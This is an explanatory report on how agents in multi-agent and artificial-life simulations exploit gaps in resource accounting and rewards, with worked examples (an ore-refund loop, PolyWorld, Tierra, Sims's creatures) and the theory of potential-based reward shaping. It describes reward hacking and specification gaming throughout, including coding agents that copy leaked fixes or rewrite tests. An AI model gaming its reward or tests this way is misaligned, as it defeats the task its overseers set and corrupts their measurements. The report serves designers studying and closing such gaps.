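# Free-Power Shortcuts in Multi-Agent Simulations: How Agents Escape Resource Costs, and How Designers Close the Gaps

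## What a simulated world charges its agents for

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model of a world in which several agents act at once, each changing what the others can do. Researchers build them to study evolution, train learning programs and watch how groups behave. In many of these worlds, actions use up resources. Moving burns energy, building consumes materials, and in some recent simulations even thinking draws on a limited supply. To keep itself supplied, an agent has to forage, plan or cooperate, which are usually the skills the designer hoped to see.

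A free-power shortcut is a way, available to agents in a simulation, of gaining an effect without spending the resources the design requires for it. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation whose organisms spent energy on every movement. Early versions did not make parents supply the energy their offspring were born with, and colonies flourished that hardly moved and lived by mating with, killing and eating one another.

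### How agents come by their behaviour

An agent is anything in the simulation that chooses actions, such as a simulated animal, a soldier in a war game or a language model playing the part of a worker. The environment is the simulated world, including its state, the actions it allows, and the rules that determine what those actions do. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but in most of the cases that matter here an algorithm finds it, based on how the environment behaves and how a score changes, with no access to what the designer meant.

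Reinforcement learning is one such method. The agent tries things, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their builders, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it. When success is too rare to learn from, designers often add a shaping reward for intermediate steps.

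In self-play, agents improve by playing against copies or past versions of themselves, so their opponents get stronger as they do. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, describes the process as a long accumulation of very small discoveries, in which the system tries variations, keeps whatever works at the moment, and repeats this millions of times. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Self-play doesn't check whether a discovery comes from good play or from a fault in the game's software.

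Evolutionary search copies a population of candidate designs with random changes and keeps some of the copies for the next round. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, distinguish two ways of deciding which to keep. An engineer can write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, for instance by how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. Or the designer can set no target and let digital organisms compete for limited nutrients, processor time or memory, so that those able to reproduce leave descendants. Without a target, the resource rules act as the reward, so a mistake in them changes what evolution selects for.

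### Keeping the books

Resource accounting is the part of the environment that records what agents hold and charges them for what they do. For each agent and each resource it comes down to one balance:

next stock = present stock + named inflows − named outflows

Every way of gaining or losing the resource needs its own entry. Eating is an inflow. The outflows include the amount each action uses and, often, a fixed drain for staying alive. If one agent gives another five units, the giver's outflow equals the receiver's inflow, so the world's total does not change. That total should change only through the sources and sinks the designer named, and testing this is called a conservation check.

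*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulation with unusually explicit energy rules, in which five agents, each run by a different language model, live through 30 simulated days. An agent earns energy by answering multiple-choice questions correctly: 200 units for an easy one, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one, split evenly if several agents solve the same question. It can give energy away, but never more than it holds. Idling uses a flat 10 units. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until it receives a donation.

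The main expense is thought. Language models produce text in small chunks called tokens, and each call to a model costs

C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens the model generates, its private reasoning included, S is the model's size (from 4 to 9 in these runs), k is 0.015 and α is normally 0.5. A thousand tokens therefore cost the smallest models 30 units and the largest one 45. An easy question pays for about 6,700 tokens of a small model's output, or about 4,400 of the largest model's, and that has to cover the day's discussion and decision-making as well as the answer.

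Hansen and colleagues note that many simulations of this kind let agents reason at any length without using resources inside the world. This alone is not a shortcut, because the design sets no charge for agents to evade. Simulations can also charge for computation when their agents are not language models. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), agents forage on a ten-by-ten grid, where they gain one unit of energy from good food and lose one to poison. They also lose energy at every step, and the amount grows with the size of their neural network.

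Other worlds track several resources at once. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), every action uses a little energy and water. Agents can reproduce only if they have gathered enough to supply the child, and when an agent dies, whatever it carried returns to the cell where it stood. Neural MMO, a survival game for training agents, handles scarcity less directly. According to *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents refill their food and water by gathering, and lose a fixed amount of health for each step that either is empty.

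### How a charge fails

"Free-power shortcut" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term, but the literature has several related terms. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer wanted. "Reward hacking" is a common synonym, and writers also refer to "environment exploits". Lehman and colleagues use "free energy" for cases where an error in simulated physics moves a creature without it expending energy. Each of these terms is broader or narrower than avoiding a resource cost, and the broad ones hide differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against combining the distinct mechanisms called "reward hacking" into a single rate.

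A charge can fail in five ways:

- The designer never wrote it. Researchers capped the processor time of evolved programs, and some programs responded by sleeping forever, as Lehman and colleagues recount, because waiting used no processor time.
- It has the wrong size. In a simulated aircraft-landing task from the same collection, braking forces too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, so a ruinous stop scored as a gentle one.
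- It falls on the wrong party. An evolved circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby PCs instead, according to Dharna and colleagues.
- The agent's timing beats it. A Minecraft agent in *AI Finds A Way* closed its inventory partway through crafting, and the item appeared although the agent had spent no materials.
- The designer waives it on purpose. One control variant of *The Energy Society* sets α to zero, so that large models pay no more per token than small ones.

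A deliberate waiver differs from the other cases because it isn't a mistake. It can be a sound experimental tool, since designers can compare runs with and without a charge to see what effect the charge has. A waiver creates a privileged action when it frees an action from a cost or limit that applies to other players or to the intended task.

The definition runs into difficulty here, because it is unclear in what sense the design attaches a cost to waiting if no line of code does. The answer has to come from the purpose of the surrounding rules. The researchers limited processor time to prevent runaway computation, and a program that never finishes defeats that purpose while obeying the limit. Designers' response to discovering the behaviour is evidence too, but not proof, because people also repair things that merely annoy them.

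### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules, but the score does not measure what the designer cares about. The designer usually fixes this by changing what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be sensible, but the environment has too few constraints, so a glitch or an omission lets the agent bypass the challenge. The designer then has to fix the bug or enforce a rule that had been left unstated.

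The dungeon game NetHack provides a clear example of a faulty reward. Winning is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress towards the end of the game. They still incurred the game's normal resource costs for every attack, but the scoring system gave them too many points for it.

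*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines software tasks in which the environment can be at fault. The agent receives a code repository as it stood before a bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. If whoever prepared the task left later history in the repository, the agent can look up the real fix and copy it. The tests are sound and the copied fix is correct, but the agent has skipped the reasoning about the code that the task was meant to exercise.

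Whether an agent has a free-power shortcut can depend on a single line of the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions a drone that earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. This drone has no free-power shortcut, because the simulator drains its battery correctly and the problem is that the reward doesn't depend on battery level. If the simulator failed to drain the battery during hovering, the drone might fly exactly as before, but it would be exploiting the environment through a free-power shortcut.

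Free power is therefore mostly an environment flaw, but Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environment flaws and reward flaws "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints jointly specify a task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three reappearing targets. It scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. Both the reward and the course seem to have contributed, since the same reward would probably not have produced the loop if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. The collection also sorts cases partly by how they were repaired. It files one StarCraft exploit under environments because the designers changed the game's boundary logic, and adds that a penalty for the same behaviour would have moved the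 case to rewards, which makes the classification a weak guide to what the agent did.

Other authors classify these exploits differently. Lehman and colleagues had already separated badly specified fitness functions from cases where evolution finds and uses software bugs. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat a simulator bug as another misspecification, a false assumption about how the world works. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they occur and separates attacks on the evaluator, such as a judging model, from attacks on the environment. It classifies rewriting tests as an attack on the environment, even though the tests produce the reward in coding tasks. The distinction between scoring errors and simulator errors nearly disappears in evolutionary worlds with no fitness function, because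 the energy balance is the only score.

### Paying less and paying nothing

An agent can also do well by needing fewer resources while still being charged in full for those it uses. A healthy environment should encourage this kind of efficiency. Hansen and colleagues measure it as the energy an agent earns from jobs divided by the energy it spends, averaged over runs, and count a ratio above one as efficient. Donations received do not count as earnings, because otherwise an agent living on gifts would appear efficient.

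Without the surcharge for model size, larger models still used more energy than smaller ones and more than they earned. Every model was then charged the same rate per token, which suggests that the larger models used more energy because they generated more text. The smaller models' advantage therefore did not come only from the lower rate the designers had given them.

Surprise is a poor test of whether an agent has cheated. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol was so unconventional that some players suspected an operator's error, yet it used one stone and one turn, like any other move. Krakovna and colleagues place it at the good end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. At the bad end they put a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over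 instead. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two ends apart.

Whether the simulation deducted the resources an action requires is a narrower question, and a record of resource levels and deductions will often settle it. This check misses some failures, such as the arm's, where the fault lies in the reward because the arm moved under the same rules as an arm that stacks blocks. We also still need to know what the designer intended, because the same motion can be legitimate in one design and a violation in another. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose designers removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low, because they wanted to see what ways of moving would turn up. The humanoid immediately fell over, which would have ended the trial under the usual rule, and slid along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground.

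## Why an unpaid action takes over a population

A free-power shortcut can go unused in a simulation until an agent finds it by chance. After that, ordinary learning tends to make the agent keep using it, and competition tends to spread it through the population. An invented example with small numbers shows how.

Suppose a game scores agents by the ore they earn per step, and each agent takes one action per step. A novice gathers 0.5 ore a step, and with enough practice could gather 3. Agents can also build a soldier for 10 ore and scrap it later for a refund, which the designer has mistakenly set at 12. Building and scrapping a soldier takes two steps and leaves the agent 2 ore richer, so this loop earns 1 ore a step. The loop takes no skill, only a starting stock of 10 ore, which a novice can gather in about 20 steps.

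### Why the learner stops practising

Many learning algorithms make small changes to a policy and keep the ones that raise income now. Here "now" has to cover at least two steps, since building a soldier looks like a loss of 10 ore until the refund arrives. Say the agent spends a share p of its time on the loop and the rest gathering, at a yield of g ore a step. Its average income per step is

income = p · 1 + (1 − p) · g

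The agent can raise its income by looping more or by gathering better. Looping more raises income at the rate 1 − g, which is 0.5 for a novice. Gathering better raises it at the rate 1 − p, the share of time the agent still spends gathering. If the agent loops nine-tenths of the time, improving its gathering yield by 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 ore a step. Once it loops all the time, better gathering adds nothing, and the agent gets no practice at it. Going back to gathering would cut its income, so it stays at 1 ore a step although it could have learned to earn 3.

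An agent would lose little by leaving the loop to practise gathering. If each step of practice adds 0.001 to its yield, the agent gathers less than the loop yields for 500 steps and falls 125 ore behind. It makes up the loss over the next 500 steps and eventually gathers three times what the loop yields. A planner that could foresee this would practise. But the learning algorithm compares policies by their current performance, and a novice gathers less than the loop yields. Luck also matters, because an agent that reached 1 ore a step before it first scrapped a soldier would have no reason to take up the loop.

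Researchers have found related problems in policy-gradient methods, which shift the probability of each action in whatever direction raises expected reward. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed a learner whose two small tasks shared some parameters. The learner's own choices produced its training data, so it learned more from the task it was already better at, and progress on that task could stall or reverse progress on the other. The problem disappeared when the learner trained directly on the right answers or on data from random actions.

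In their model, the stall is a long plateau, and the learner turns to the neglected task once it has mastered the favoured one. The stall is harder to escape in the ore game because looping and gathering compete for the same steps, so mastering the loop frees no time for gathering.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) examines a simpler problem, in which a better action exists but the learner has almost stopped trying it. A standard policy gradient eventually finds the best action, but it can take exponentially long to leave a poor one. The ore game is harder because gathering becomes the better action only after 500 steps of practice. Forced exploration would still help. If the agent had to gather on one step in 20 and learned from it, it would complete that practice in 10,000 steps and would no longer favor the loop.

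### When looping really is the best policy

If the refund is 20 ore, the loop makes 10 ore every two steps, or 5 ore a step, which is more than even an expert gatherer makes. In general, a refund of R ore yields (R − 10)/2 ore a step. When R is between 11 and 16, the loop beats a novice's gathering but not an expert's, so agents can get stuck looping before they learn to gather well. When R is above 16, the loop beats both, and looping is the best strategy in the flawed simulation.

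Designers need to know which of the two situations they face. Demonstrations by skilled players, more exploration or a head start in gathering can all get an agent past a trap, even if the bug remains. With a refund of 20, though, none of these will work for long, and a stronger learning algorithm will probably find the loop sooner, so the designer has to change the rules or the score. One way to tell the situations apart is to put an agent that already has the skill into the world, let it keep learning, and see whether it gives the skill up.

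The CoastRunners boat looks like a case of a faulty optimum. Its trainers reported that circling the lagoon scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, as Dharna and colleagues recount. StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recharge to earn reward for damaging them again may be another case.

A case from the game Pokémon Red is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that earned a bonus whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The bonus got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden, who trained the agent, raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

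The agent could evidently explore once watching the flowers stopped earning it reward. But the fix changed the reward, so we can't tell from the recovery whether exploring would have earned more under the old one, and therefore whether the flowers were a trap. Whidden thought watching the flowers satisfied the original objective better than travelling did.

### What other agents add

So far, this report has considered a single learner. In a population, agents also copy one another, or under evolution those that do well leave more copies of themselves, so a small advantage compounds.

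Suppose exploiters make up 1 percent of a population, and each leaves 1.1 copies in the next generation for every copy that a non-exploiter leaves. The easiest quantity to follow is the odds, the number of exploiters divided by the number of everyone else. The odds start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after t generations

odds = (1/99) · 1.1^t

Exploiters are half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.1^t = 99. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 = 4.595 / 0.0953, or about 48 generations. The growth is easy to miss at first because exploiters are only about 9 percent of the population after 24 generations. After 96 generations, they are about 99 percent.

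The ore game gives much larger advantages. If agents leave copies in proportion to their income, loopers with a refund of 12 leave twice as many as novices and exceed half the population in seven generations. Among experts, the same loopers would leave a third as many copies as their neighbours and die out. With a refund of 20, they spread among experts too, reaching half the population in about nine generations. The distinction between a trap and a faulty optimum therefore applies to populations as well, where an exploit's spread depends on which agents are already there when it appears.

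This calculation assumes a large population, faithful copying and a constant advantage. Chance matters while exploiters are few. If the number of copies each exploiter makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, a lone exploiter has only about an 18 percent chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants, although each rediscovery gives the exploit another chance to spread. The refund never runs out, because its ore is created from nothing, but the exploiters' advantage can still shrink. Where gatherers share limited deposits, each one that switches to the loop leaves more ore for the rest, and the population may settle into a mixture of gatherers and exploiters.

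Competition makes it riskier for an agent to practise gathering. While it practises, it falls up to 125 ore behind a looping opponent, enough to buy 12 soldiers. If the opponent attacks then, the agent may not survive to benefit from its skill. Practising would get a lone agent out of the trap, but an agent with opponents can be defeated before it pays off, so it has to copy the shortcut or risk defeat.

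Agents with a common goal can also get stuck on a worse action. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a cooperative world in which two agents do strictly better if both choose action a than if both choose b. Policy gradient still leads both agents to b if they start close enough to it. The example contains no unpaid action, but it suggests that shared interests alone won't move a group away from a worse action.

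Once every agent uses a shortcut, scores depend little on the skill the designer wanted. If two agents gather 0.5 and 0.9 ore a step, the better one collects 80 percent more when both only gather. If both spend 95 percent of their time on the 1-ore loop, they collect 0.975 and 0.995 ore a step, a difference of about 2 percent. Selection for gathering almost vanishes, and random changes can erode the skill with little effect on scores.

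Self-play can hide this, because two equal copies each win about half the time whatever they are good at. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that self-play is particularly likely to reinforce errors in a system's model of its world, since the feedback depends on the same faulty model. He makes this remark without testing it, but it fits the ore game well, because playing against every opponent in training reinforces the agent's belief that soldiers are a source of ore.

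### Bonuses that no loop can farm

A designer may add a shaping reward to help novices stuck at 0.5 ore a step, but this can create a new loop, this time in the reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

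Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this. They give every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the agent's reward when it moves. In a navigation task, the potential might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal, so the agent earns a bonus for moving closer and loses the same amount for moving back.

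Without discounting, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Around a loop that visits states 1 to n and returns to state 1, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + [Φ(3) − Φ(2)] + … + [Φ(1) − Φ(n)] = 0

Over a full loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero whatever numbers the designer chose. The agent gains nothing from the bonus, however many times it goes round.

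Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the difference with a small bicycle problem. Four positions lie on the way to a goal. Each move between them loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100, so a direct ride from the far end scores 97. If every forward move between positions also earns a 3-point bonus, with no deduction for going back, the direct ride scores 106. A rider who goes back one position and forward again scores 107, and each further detour adds another point. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, and 9 for the goal, going back loses an extra 3 points. The direct ride still scores 106, but one detour lowers the total to 104.

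The argument also works in reverse. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the requirement that bonuses around every loop sum to zero. If two routes lead from one state to another and a third leads back, each outward route forms a loop with the return, so both must give the same total bonus. The designer can then pick a starting state and define every other state's potential as the total bonus collected on the way there. A pricing test for loops that build and scrap things relies on the same cancellation.

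Most reinforcement learning discounts the future, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Plain differences no longer cancel. Suppose an agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back, with γ at 0.99. It gains 3 at once, and the loss of 3 comes a step later and counts as only 2.97, so each round trip makes a profit of 0.03. Ng and colleagues therefore use

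F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action that leads from s to s′. The outward step now pays 2.97 and the return costs a discounted 2.97. Over any path of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If the potentials are bounded, the first term fades as T grows, and every policy is left with the same constant, −Φ(s_0). A constant cannot change which policy is best. In tasks that end, designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero so that the ending adds nothing either.

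Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this result is often overstated. Single steps in a loop can still give a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total return by looping for the bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other form of bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

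Bahrpeyma reports that potential-based bonuses also leave the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The bonuses therefore preserve bad equilibria as well as good ones. If the scrap refund is 20, looping is still the best policy after the bonuses are added, because they don't correct the fault in the task.

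### What the guarantee leaves to the learner

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on agents that had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The agents saw only a small area around themselves. One bonus rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalize moving away. An agent could collect it repeatedly by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Doing so forever would earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

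None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and their final policies looped in almost every trial. With the same distance signal in potential form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task, compared with 19 of 20 with no bonus. The potential form avoided the one-way bonus's damage, but it didn't make straight-line distance a useful guide. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning in the lava task.

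Even the potential form of shaping had side effects while agents were learning. Because the potential was zero at final states, an agent that stepped into lava halfway to the goal received a bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. This evened out over a whole trial, so dying was never the best policy. But with the straight-line potential and the wider view, agents died in 53 percent of early training trials, compared with 23 percent without shaping.

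Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and a narrower view got stuck in loops on the wall task and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the discount correction adds at every step. They reversed its sign, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is still unknown. The grids are tiny and the experiments used one learning algorithm with one set of settings, so the failure rates may not carry over to other tasks. But the failures show that agents can still get stuck when the best policy is exactly the one the designer wanted.

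Designers who have a language model write their reward function usually lose the guarantee too, unless they require the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which did not restrict its rewards this way, singles out bonuses that repeat at every step, because they can make it worthwhile for an agent to delay finishing. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

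## Free energy in artificial life

Researchers in artificial life let populations of simulated organisms evolve, often with no reward function. Without one, designers cannot prevent energy exploits by choosing a safer reward bonus, so they have to get the energy rules right. Energy limits are still common in the field. In *JaxLife* (2024), a simulated world of evolving agents, each cell of terrain determines how much energy each action uses there. Agents can also alter the terrain, so where an action uses little energy, they may have done the work that made this possible.

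### PolyWorld's cannibals

Yaeger built PolyWorld to find out whether complex survival behaviour could emerge without anyone programming it in. Its organisms live on a flat plane where food grows at random. Each organism sees a thin strip of coloured pixels, which feeds a neural network with one output for each of seven actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening its view, and brightening its face. In each time step it uses

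energy = strength × (cost of actions + cost of brain + fixed drain)

Each action uses energy in proportion to how strongly its output neuron fires, so an attack at half activation uses half as much energy as one at full activation. Eating also uses energy. The brain's energy use rises in proportion to the number of neurons and the number of connections between them. Strength is an inherited trait that typically ranges from 0.5 to 2, so the strongest organisms use four times as much energy as the weakest for the same behaviour, but their attacks do more damage.

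Each organism has two stores of energy, a health store and a food store, and eating fills both. Attacks drain only the health store, and the organism dies when it reaches zero. The food store determines how much food the corpse provides, so a predator can kill its prey without reducing the food it gets.

In the early versions, parents did not supply their offspring's energy, so every birth added energy to the world. In the later rules, each parent gives up a fraction of its remaining energy, set by a gene, and the newborn starts with the sum of the two contributions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy, its parents use 10 units to mate, and killing and eating it takes another 20. If the colony recovers all 100 units from the corpse, it gains 70 units under the early rules. Under the later rules, the parents have to supply the 100 units, so the colony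 loses 30.

Yaeger called the organisms that lived this way "indolent cannibals", and they never went far from their parents or offspring. Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, describes a "cannibal cult" whose members formed clumps and could meet all their needs without moving. After Yaeger balanced the energy properly, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where organisms that steer badly tend to collect.

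The later rules may still have contained a smaller gap. A designer can set a minimum amount of food energy that every corpse provides, so an organism that died with less stored energy than this would add energy to the world. Yaeger reports no species that lived on this added energy.

Yaeger concluded that the colonies' main benefit was a ready supply of mates. To test whether they formed because the young were free food, he removed the food that organisms normally leave when they die, and cannibal colonies still emerged.

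Free energy could still have played a role. Removing the corpses prevents one use of the energy that appears at birth, but a newborn can also live on that energy directly. PolyWorld's organisms typically had their first offspring after about 100 time steps, so a newborn with enough energy to last that long, and a mate beside it, could reproduce without ever eating. Yaeger does not report whether parents were already supplying their offspring's energy in the runs without corpses. If they weren't, the colonies may still have depended on free energy. If they were, staying close to mates was worthwhile even without it, which would also help explain the flare-ups in the corners. Free energy is therefore a better explanation of how common the colonies were than of why they formed.

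Taking energy from parents at each birth did not guarantee skilled behaviour either. In a later world with deadly edges, a species that Yaeger called "dervishes" survived by turning rapidly, which kept them from falling off and still brought them into contact with food and each other. "Edge runners" circled the border, where they found mates and fed on others that had died there. Neither strategy required vision, although PolyWorld was designed to make vision useful.

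Organisms that sought out food and followed one another appeared only in the most recent simulation that Yaeger describes. By then he had also given the organisms a new kind of neural network, which he thinks probably mattered. He reports no run that combined the new networks with free births, so we can't tell how much the energy repair contributed. The cannibals had benefited from staying in clumps in one place because it kept mates close by. The followers got the same benefit while moving in small swarms that drifted towards fresh food.

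These findings come mainly from watching the simulations. Yaeger did not measure how often each species arose, and he changed the program almost continuously between runs. He also notes that species emerged both with and without various errors in the code, so a bug in a world does not by itself explain the behaviour seen there.

### Borrowed code and stolen time in Tierra

Tierra's organisms are small computer programs. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as their energy and memory as their material. The programs share a memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, and each gets a short turn on the processor. When the memory is about 80 percent full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly those that are old or make many errors. The programs mutate through random changes to their code.

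Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, and reserves a block of memory that size. It then calls a routine that copies it into the new block one instruction at a time. The whole process takes 839 processor steps the first time.

In Tierra, changing one bit can produce a parasite. The change turns the marker for the copying routine into another end marker, so the program calculates its length as 45 instructions and leaves the routine out of its offspring. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra only prevents programs from overwriting one another, so any program can run a neighbour's code. When the offspring searches for a copying routine, it finds one in a nearby program and uses it.

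The parasite in Tierra runs its host's copying routine on its own processor time, so it takes no energy from the host. It saves energy because it has 35 fewer instructions to copy than the ancestor, at about 10 steps each. This gives it an advantage when the system favours small programs. Ray deliberately left each program's code open for others to run, and Tierra's rules take no extra energy for doing so. The parasite is closer to an efficient organism than to one with a free-power shortcut, although it depends on others to carry the code it needs.

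That dependence also limits how far parasites can spread, whereas the faulty refund in the ore game had no such limit. When hosts become scarce, most parasites cannot find a copying routine within reach, and they die off. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Some 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to parasites, and 51-instruction parasites evolved that could get past it. Ray also found 80-instruction "hyper-parasites". When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the location and length stored there with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

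The hyper-parasite steals energy from the parasite without creating any. It gains exactly the processor time that the parasite loses, so a conservation check would not detect the theft. To prevent this, a designer would need a rule about who may use the time as well as a correct total.

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Some of their descendants shrank to 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to similar programs, because they relied on neighbours to pass control back. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded these groups by settling between two cooperators and capturing control as it passed.

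Exploitation by a parasite helped more kinds of host program survive in the one such comparison Ray reports. He turned off mutation and started with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Programs in Tierra also became much more efficient. The smallest program that could copy itself had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to make a copy, compared with the ancestor's 839, a 5.75-fold improvement. Most of the improvement came from its size, since the ancestor had 3.6 times as many instructions to copy. The smaller program also used about 6.6 steps per instruction, down from 10.5, a further improvement by a factor of 1.6.

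This improvement was real, since the 22-instruction program could reproduce without a host, but it is less clear how much exploitation contributed. Exploitation may have helped by leading to the cooperators, which evolved after hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites. Cooperation let them use shorter markers and therefore less code. However, Ray does not report matching runs without parasites, and the system in these runs favoured small programs, which would have encouraged shrinking anyway.

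The mutation rates also cast doubt on whether exploitation caused the improvement. Programs improved fastest at the highest rate that did not destabilise the population, but the richest mix of hosts and parasites appeared at somewhat lower rates. If exploitation had been the main cause, one might expect programs to improve fastest where exploitation was most common. The comparison isn't decisive, because more frequent mutation can speed up evolution for other reasons. The efficiency gain shows only that useful skills can develop in a world full of exploitation.

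Tierra also had an accounting loophole. Ray could give each program processor time in proportion to its size, so that larger programs would not be at a disadvantage. The system measured a program's size by the memory it had reserved, even if it left some unused. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a program that was 36 instructions long but reserved 72 memory cells, because it doubled its length before requesting memory. It left half the cells unused and got twice the processor time.

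The same program had evolved a real improvement in its copying routine. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and jumped back to the start of the loop. Its descendant copied three instructions on each pass, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. With fewer checks and jumps, it needed six steps to copy each instruction instead of 10.

Without the loophole, the descendant would have needed only five steps to copy each instruction. Because it had doubled its recorded length, it had to count down twice per instruction to avoid copying past its real end. This made its code slower, but the program still gained because its processor time also doubled, making six steps equivalent to three. Its speed of reproduction therefore came from both a real skill and an accounting error, and anyone who only counted its descendants could not have separated the two.

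### Energy from faulty physics

In worlds with simulated bodies, errors in the physics can supply energy too. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents a film of creatures made of jointed blocks that evolved to swim, walk and jump, and mentions separate outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating". Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when a creature moved quickly.

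A weight on a frictionless spring shows how this creates energy. Let x be the weight's distance from rest, v its velocity, and ω its natural frequency in radians per second. Its energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should never change. In one time step of length h, Euler's method changes x to x + hv and v to v − hω²x. If we put these new values into the energy formula, the terms containing both x and v cancel, and the result is

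new energy = (1 + ω²h²) · old energy

The weight therefore gains energy at every step, and the gain grows with the square of its frequency. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings about once every three seconds (ω = 2) gains about 4 percent in a second. One that swings ten times as fast has about 50 times its original energy after a second. Sims's simulator was more complicated, but the example shows why an error that hardly affects slow paddling can be very useful to a creature that twitches.

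The method that Sims eventually published estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly. Jumping creatures had exploited a different bug, in the collision code. They could throw themselves into the air by touching the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed these faults, Lehman and colleagues report, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. This is better evidence than PolyWorld provides that a source of free energy can displace the behaviour a designer wants, although it is a recollection and not a controlled comparison.

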